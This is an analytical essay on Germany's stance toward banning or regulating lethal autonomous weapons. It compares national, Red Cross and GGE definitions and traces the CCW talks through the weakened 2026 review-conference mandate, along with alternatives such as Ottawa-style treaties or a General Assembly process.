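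Three examples show how far the texts differ. The first is a frigate gun that, in automatic mode, fires at incoming missiles without waiting for approval. The second is a loitering munition that searches an area for anything matching a stored profile and chooses what to attack. The third is a weapon beyond all human control, which picks its own targets, changes its own mission and ignores any order to stop. The table applies each text to these examples, which do not appear in the texts.

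| Text | Air-defence gun | Loitering munition | Weapon beyond human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| German definition, 2018 | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Rejects only if designed primarily to harm people, able to learn and self-aware |
| Franco-German proposal, 2021 | Regulates, if it counts as "lethal" | Regulates | Prohibits |
| German government, 2026 | Leaves alone, as automated | Regulates, if under human control | Prohibits |
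| Red Cross proposal | Regulates | Regulates; prohibits if unpredictable or if the profile describes people | Prohibits |
| Campaign clause, 2021 (reading "and" as "or") | Regulates | Regulates; prohibits if unpredictable or if the profile describes people | Prohibits |
| GGE definition, 2026 | Covers, without prohibiting or regulating | Covers, without prohibiting or regulating | Covers, without prohibiting or regulating |

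None of the texts would ban the air-defence gun. Even a two-tier treaty with the Red Cross's much wider ban would allow it, so Germany does not need a narrow definition to protect its frigates.

The loitering munition is the hardest case, and it is already on the market. Çetin and Menninger mention the Israeli Mini Harpy, which its maker advertises as having a fully autonomous mode. If the target profile describes tanks, the Red Cross and the Franco-German proposal would both allow the weapon under rules. If the profile describes people, the Red Cross would ban the weapon, while France and Germany would still only regulate it. Sauer would be stricter than the government here too. He accepts that a frigate can defend itself automatically, but says that when infantry use a loitering munition in a city, a person must select and engage the targets. Germany also has a military interest in these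 weapons. In its answer to the AfD, the government listed AI-supported loitering munitions among the modern technology that NATO needs for credible deterrence.

Nearly everyone would ban weapons beyond human control, and such a ban would give up little, since it is hard to see why an army would want them. But Germany's 2018 definition doesn't cover all of these weapons. Altmann pointed out in 2019 that it leaves out weapons aimed at objects, even if there are people inside them. A weapon designed to destroy tanks would therefore fall outside the definition, even if it did not respond to any orders.

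The GGE definition does not have this gap. The chair expressly ruled out the test of a weapon's purpose, which the German ministry still uses in its guidelines. Germany did not object when the GGE adopted the report, so it has accepted a much broader definition in Geneva than the one its ministry uses. This answers much of Pletsch's objection, although campaigners complained that states had weakened the definition in the final hours.

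It does not settle what a treaty should ban. The chair called it a working characterisation, and Turkey declared before the adoption that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the Red Cross's blog on 3 December, still argues for a wider ban, with a specific prohibition of anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Germany has so far proposed banning these weapons only if they are beyond human control.

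## Whether to leave a forum that decides by consensus

By the end of his first visit to Geneva, in August 2019, Pletsch saw no prospect of the CCW producing a ban. At Russia's insistence, the states had only seven days of formal meetings that year, so they moved some of the work to informal ones. In his article for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, he explains that informal meetings have no interpreters, which puts delegations that don't work in English at a disadvantage, and that smaller states may struggle to pay for the extra trips.

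The delegates removed the references to human control from the year's report, as the United States had demanded, and weakened or deleted passages that could have pointed towards a negotiating mandate. Pletsch considered the Russian delegation's low point to be its statement that autonomy was not a central feature of autonomous weapons.

In March, Pletsch had still thought a binding ban was possible at the UN. But if two states fought over single words and a few meeting days in a non-binding report, they were unlikely to accept a treaty.

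### Pletsch's dilemma

Pletsch therefore wants the government either to seek a treaty outside the CCW or to stop claiming that it means its pledge. In his view, a government that stays and celebrates results like that of August 2019 is not serious. He thinks Germany could lead the way out of the Geneva talks and write a binding treaty with partner states.

The argument assumes that a treaty without the blocking states would fulfil the pledge. But in 2018 the governing parties promised an Ächtung "worldwide", and a treaty without the United States and Russia would not be worldwide. A minister who takes the pledge seriously could therefore stay in the forum where those two countries take part. Japan made a similar argument in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). It wanted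 to keep working with all 128 parties, "including major players", because this would make the rules effective.

Pletsch acknowledges the appeal of a CCW protocol. He writes that many states might join it, and that their practice could turn its rules into customary international law, which also binds states that never joined. But he thinks this would take a long time, and that at most the 1980 protocol on mines has reached that status. His dilemma doesn't account for a government that knows all this and stays in the forum in good faith.

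The good-faith explanation could account for any amount of failure, since a government can always ask for two more years. It is convincing only if the government uses its place in the CCW to demand negotiations and has some idea of when to give up on the CCW. Germany did demand negotiations there in 2025, but it has been much vaguer about when it would give up.

### Ottawa and Oslo

Pletsch's models are two treaties that states wrote after the CCW disappointed them. The CCW's protocol on mines was so narrow that it hardly changed what armies did, and many states found its 1996 revision still too weak, especially on anti-personnel mines. Canada, Belgium and Germany were among the countries that then sought support for a treaty outside the UN. In October 1996, Canada invited states to write one, and they signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. It bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer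 of anti-personnel mines and had 164 parties when Pletsch wrote.

Norway led the effort on cluster munitions. The Oslo process began in 2007, the text was ready for signature in 2008, and the treaty entered into force in 2010. By 2019, 108 states had signed it and 106 had ratified it. Each group wrote its treaty in less than two years, whereas states had been discussing autonomous weapons in the CCW for five years by 2019.

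The Ottawa landmine treaty is the more awkward precedent for Germany. Germany helped to create the treaty and signed it although the United States, Russia and China did not, so German governments can't easily argue that a weapons treaty is pointless without the main military powers.

They can argue that such treaties are fragile. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the Ottawa treaty. All five border Russia, which never joined. Germany's *Statement on Conventional Weapons, UN General Assembly, 80th Session, First Committee* (2025), delivered to the disarmament committee that October, described the withdrawals as an effect of Russia's war against Ukraine and said the treaty's norms were as important as ever. That may be so, but a country that fears its neighbour will find it hard to give up a weapon the neighbour keeps. Autonomous weapons would probably be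 even harder to give up, because armies expect far more from them than from landmines.

This is a serious objection to Pletsch's proposal, but it has limits. Most parties to the Ottawa treaty have stayed in it, and a state can also withdraw from a CCW protocol. A two-tier treaty would also place fewer restrictions on a country that fears attack. Even the Red Cross's version would let Finland keep automatic air defences and munitions that search for tanks.

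Pletsch saw some value in the Geneva talks. He called the CCW a possible incubator, because government experts meet there and draw attention to the problems of particular weapons, which can lead more states to favour regulation or a ban, if necessary outside the CCW. Support has grown since then. In 2018, 28 states wanted a ban. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the research team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument. It also counts 76 that would negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority.

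A process outside the CCW could therefore begin with more declared supporters than the cluster munitions treaty had parties in 2019. Not all of them would join a treaty that the United States rejected, and the NATO members among them would face particular pressure not to. The incubator argument also weakens Pletsch's dilemma, because if years of talks win support for a treaty, a government that wanted one had good reason to stay in Geneva in 2019.

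### What Germany signed in 2025

In a November 2024 paper for the CCW's annual meeting, Germany (2024) acknowledged "immense difficulties" over the human role in decisions to use force but still thought consensus was possible. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that at the meeting Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure without restrictions on observers, so the parties met only informally. A year later the annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will.

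Between those two meetings, on 5 September 2025, Germany joined 38 other CCW parties and three observer states in declaring that they were ready to negotiate, a step critics had found lacking in 2019. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), they called the chair's draft, known as the rolling text, a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW. Brazil had drafted the statement with Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (United Nations, 2025). Germany signed the statement but did not initiate it, though critics could no longer accuse it of merely wanting to talk.

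The statement's signatories wanted to negotiate "an instrument" but did not say that it had to be legally binding, though Germany had backed a binding protocol the year before. The British campaign group Article 36 pointed out that the rolling text also contained no ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the group already thought it close to likely that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument.

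Article 36 also describes how a government can use its loyalty to the CCW to obstruct a treaty. In May 2025 Britain helped lead a joint statement at the UN in New York that praised the CCW as the best chance of progress. According to Article 36, the purpose was to stop states from taking the subject to another forum. Four months later Britain did not join the call for negotiations in the CCW. Britain's conduct fits Pletsch's description of a government that likes the forum because nothing happens there, while Germany's conduct no longer fit it, at least on this point.

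In its October speech to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, Germany was more cautious again. It promised to support the GGE and called on all members to fulfil the group's mandate. That mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so a state could help fulfil it without wanting a treaty.

### The weakened text of September 2026

The GGE finished its work early on 5 September 2026, after a night of negotiations in which the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording. Rohrbach (2026) reports in *Maschine am Abzug* that the delegates removed a reference to ethical standards, the explicit reference to human rights, and the requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. They also weakened or cut passages on how to apply existing law, such as when a weapon needs a new legal review after a software update.

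The same two countries weakened the text as in August 2019, and they again attacked the human role, among other things. Germany's reaction was also similar. In 2019 its disarmament commissioner welcomed a "strong" result. At a meeting held from 7 to 9 September 2026 to prepare the review conference, the German ambassador congratulated the parties on their consensus and said that it "sends the right signal", according to the United Nations transcript.

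Pletsch's test is too strict. It treats any government that welcomes such a text as not serious, but several governments that clearly wanted a treaty were also pleased. New Zealand was encouraged by the discussions and called for a binding framework. Austria, one of the most persistent supporters of a ban, wanted the agreed elements to serve as a basis for negotiations. It is also not very significant that Germany did not object to the cuts, because a veto is of little use to a government that wants rules. If Germany had blocked the weakened text, there would have been no text, and Russia could have accepted that more easily than Germany.

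At the September meeting, Austria, Sri Lanka and the State of Palestine demanded a negotiating mandate, and Panama called for a new protocol. France hoped for a weaker mandate "to discuss a future instrument". The German ambassador endorsed the European Union's statement but then, in national remarks, spoke only of moving on and finding consensus. Germany had signed the call for negotiations a year earlier but did not repeat it in its own name at this meeting.

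The German ambassador announced a contribution of 50,000 euros to help poorer states attend CCW meetings, which partly answers Pletsch's complaint that small delegations can't afford them. Germany was less active on the mandate. Fersen (2026) reports in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed one in October. Germany was not among them. Its membership of NATO and the EU does little to excuse this, since Belgium belongs to both.

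### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The prospects for the review conference were poor. On 6 November the Bundestag's research service judged a binding protocol rather unlikely because the United States and Russia opposed it. The conference opened ten days later, and Russia began by blocking the agenda.

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, who thinks states should now look for a treaty elsewhere, gives the most detailed account of the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and how the proposal's supporters then gave up one part after another. The table follows that account.

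| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments, with the main points in square brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
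| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Russia also reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". By 2:00 on Saturday, the majority had dropped its demand that the result be binding. It then dropped the word "negotiate", and Russia had offered nothing comparable in return.

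Most observers criticized the result. In taz's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026), the news agency dpa called it only a minimal consensus. Stop Killer Robots, to which DFG-VK belongs, was disappointed and called it the lowest common denominator. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, whose colleague Mark Brakel had signed the 2021 statement with Pletsch, called it an "empty agreement" that would prolong the discussions for years.

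The Swiss foreign ministry was much happier. In a press release reproduced by Ziegler, it welcomed the mandate to begin drafting an instrument as a significant step forward. The ministry had a reason to present the conference as a success, since a Swiss ambassador had presided over it, but it has a point. The GGE's old mandate was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, and a proposal on Thursday evening would have kept those verbs in the new mandate. The states did at least agree to draft the instrument itself.

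The states did not agree on whether the text will bind anyone, and any state can still block it when the draft is finished. The Swiss reading is therefore too generous. Pletsch was right in 2019 about what the CCW can deliver, and he named the right two countries. The result is also a defeat for the position Germany signed in 2025. The signatories were convinced that remaining differences could be resolved before the GGE's mandate expired, and that negotiations could deal with whatever was left. Instead, the group reached agreement by deleting much of what was in dispute, and no negotiations followed.

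### The General Assembly

Besides following the Ottawa or Oslo model, states that want to avoid the veto could use the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the conference that negotiated it, and the Assembly adopted the treaty a few days later. An Assembly process would have the advantage of including the many UN members that have never joined the CCW.

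An agreement seems to have enough support to pass by majority vote. Fersen, citing the newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, reports that 163 states in the Assembly supported the call for one, while Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel opposed it. Germany was not one of the five opponents. But the call was for an agreement negotiated in Geneva, so a government could vote for it and still refuse to negotiate anywhere else.

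Nothing in Germany's statements before the review conference suggests that it would follow others out of the CCW. In another paper of November 2024, Germany (2024) called the possibility of addressing new challenges in this forum crucial. In 2025 it asked for negotiations "within the CCW", and in September 2026 it declared itself fully committed to the convention. Yet in its October 2025 and September 2026 speeches, it also praised the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which exist only because states stopped waiting for the CCW. In the second speech, it called them "indispensable pillars" of humanitarian arms control.

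Until November 2026, staying was a reasonable choice even for a government that wanted a ban. In August, António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had appealed to states to start negotiations and called the review conference the clearest path available. Austria and the other sponsors of the October mandate tried that path. It is now closed until at least 2028 unless Russia changes its mind, and the good-faith explanation for staying has become much harder to defend. A German government that still wants a binding treaty will have to explain why it expects Russia to accept in 2028 what it refused in 2026, or help to write the treaty elsewhere.
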